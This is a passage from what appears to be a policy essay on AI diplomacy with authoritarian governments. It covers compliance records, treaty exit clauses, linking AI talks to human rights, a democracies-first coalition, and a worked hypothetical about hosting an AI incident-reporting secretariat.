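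The host must also believe that the organisers would impose the penalty. When the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, in 1988, the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. Few organisers would move a summit of thousands of people at short notice, and hosts know this. Conditions therefore have more force if organisers set them before awarding the event, as Qatar's labour reforms suggest.

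### Records and exits

Publishing a record of compliance reduces the prestige of a ruler who signs and does nothing. The record needs fixed definitions. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) reports Anthropic's count, from May, that three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations. Concordia's later figure was five of ten. The difference could look like rapid progress, but the two organisations may have counted different companies over different periods. A neutral body should do the counting, because Anthropic competes with those companies and argued for a larger American lead in the paper that gave its count.

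Publishing what governments report does not verify it, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that earlier inspection regimes took decades to build. If a scheme publishes the details of every accident, governments will report fewer accidents. Publishing only the number of reports and how quickly each government sent them would avoid most of that problem.

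A treaty without an exit clause generally gives members no right to leave, unless its nature or the parties' intentions imply that right. Finke examined nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. Finke recommends a fixed term for an AI agreement, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the agreement's limits.

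A fixed term also limits the prestige of membership, because a government has to earn its place again, and the others can let its membership lapse without expelling it. But Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to race. Finke's four-month notice period is shorter than most in a sample of 86 agreements. It would let a democracy leave a discredited agreement quickly, but it would let a cheating government do the same. No clause can restrain a determined government. The UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

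### Should AI talks depend on human rights?

Linkage makes cooperation in one area depend on conduct in another. Britain adopted a mild form before the Bletchley summit, when it said in its China policy that cooperation "will depend on the choices China makes", as Chatham House noted. Stronger versions would suspend AI talks until a government released prisoners or stopped using AI to track minorities.

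Linkage, which makes cooperation conditional on human rights, has a discouraging record. Its supporters argue that a government should have to improve human rights to gain foreign recognition, and that dissidents will take talks without conditions as a sign that they don't matter. In 1974 Congress tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to free emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement, and the number of Jews it let leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. It rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Moscow wanted an arms treaty and better trade terms, so Soviet leaders did respond to incentives, though not to a public ultimatum. In 1993 President Bill Clinton made China's trade status conditional on human rights progress. China made little progress, and Clinton dropped the condition a year later.

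Others would keep safety cooperation separate from human rights disputes. Patell and Guest answer a similar objection to reassuring adversaries by noting that the United States would do so for its own benefit, to make war less likely. If a warning channel protects Americans from a runaway Chinese model, suspending it over a political trial would harm Americans too. Beijing would know this and might reasonably doubt a threat to suspend it.

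Ronald Reagan pursued human rights and arms control on separate tracks. In February 1983 he privately asked Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, to help a group of Pentecostal Christians who had been living in the American embassy in Moscow since 1978. Reagan promised not to boast about it, and within months they were free to emigrate. The Soviet government acted in return for Reagan's silence, not for a public ceremony, while arms talks continued on their own timetable. But when the tracks are separate, a government can stall indefinitely on human rights without consequences elsewhere, and outsiders cannot tell whether quiet diplomacy is happening at all.

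Tying benefits to a government's human rights record seems most defensible when the benefits are things that rulers want and democracies can spare, such as state visits, hosting rights and joint appearances. Democracies could withhold these over repression while keeping a channel open for AI incidents.

Linkage can also work the other way, with governments using trade pressure to obtain an AI agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Beijing can use the same method, since the AI dialogue is already part of the trade talks.

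### Agreeing among democracies first

A rival strategy is to postpone most of these choices. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny key resources to adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy (the "carrot"). *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* adds that the same technology was meant to defeat censorship in autocracies, so a government that depends on censorship would have good reason to refuse the benefits too.

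In 2026, Amodei kept the coalition but left more room for negotiation. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a coalition that would start with like-minded democracies and admit any country that met its standards, including a rejection of AI-powered repression. This makes linkage an entry test. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He added that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

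On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should join a global, verifiable pause that included China but should not pause alone, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low". He considered it more realistic for democracies to slow down while export controls and better security held China back, with some negotiated restraint such as incident hotlines.

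Amodei's critics also disagree with one another. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* that only machines would win a race between America and China. Leavy (2026) made a hawkish objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard (2026) agreed in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that America wants "technological hegemony", and that Chinese researchers complained that he wanted cooperation and containment at once.

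*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) makes the objection most relevant to legitimacy. It argues that inspectors need access to dangerous sites outside the coalition as well as inside it, and that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections, which served rivals as well as friends. The treaty's history supports the argument more strongly than Ryan claims, because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together before most other governments joined. But the treaty also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, which makes it an awkward model of fairness.

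The best precedent for Amodei's order of steps is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In December 1979 the NATO governments agreed both to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to offer Moscow talks on limiting them. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, when the first missiles arrived, but talks resumed in 1985 and led to the treaty, helped by Gorbachev's coming to power. However, the treaty set the same limit for both sides, zero, whereas Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead, an arrangement Salib expects China to refuse.

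A lead also gives democracies less time than it may seem to, because delaying a model by about eight months would use up all of it. It makes sense for allies to agree on testing standards first, since they can do so sooner. But waiting until the coalition is strong to talk to China about accidents has no comparable benefit, because a hotline gives neither side an advantage in the race.

### An invented case: who hosts the secretariat?

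Suppose 40 governments plan to report serious AI incidents to one another, such as the theft of a model or a system its operators cannot shut down. An authoritarian state with several strong AI developers offers to join if the secretariat, the permanent office that receives and forwards the reports, is in its capital.

An authoritarian state given an office in exchange for reports would gain the office and the prestige on the first day, but it would supply the reports one at a time and could stop at any time. Its security services might also read reports about weaknesses in other countries' models before those weaknesses were fixed, so other members might withhold reports.

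The formula used earlier can compare the options, here with invented numbers. The baseline risk is 10%, and the scheme covers 10% of that risk with the state and 5% without it. The chance that the effect is additional is always 0.9.

| Option | Chance of compliance | Risk removed (points) | Political cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without the state | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
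| Accept, with no safeguards | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Accept, with safeguards | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Neutral secretariat; the state hosts a yearly conference | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Letting the state host without safeguards is the worst option, but not by much. Hosting with safeguards is better than exclusion if the safeguards keep compliance above about 67%. A neutral secretariat is clearly the best option if the state agrees to it. Proposing one as a counter-offer is worthwhile if the state has more than about a 23% chance of accepting, even if a refusal would end the negotiation.

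The convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents is a precedent for such a counter-offer. The Soviet Union signed it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, with the IAEA in Vienna as the central office. It also shows the limit of any such scheme. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident there had caused it.

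If the state insists on the secretariat, the members could ask for these terms:

- The scheme covers a fixed list of technical incidents, which excludes anything a chatbot says about politics.
- The state reports as an observer for a year before the office opens, and officials, not leaders, attend the opening.
- Every report goes at the same moment to a second office in another country, and allies exchange the most sensitive details separately.
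- Staff have legal immunity, and independent researchers can submit reports directly.
- The secretariat publishes each member's number of reports and response times every year.
- The right to host ends after five years unless two-thirds of members renew it.

A government that mainly wanted warnings, or even the prestige of an international office, would lose little by agreeing to a second copy of every report, but one that wanted to control the reports would find this term the hardest to accept. If the state refused, the members would have good reason to go ahead without it.
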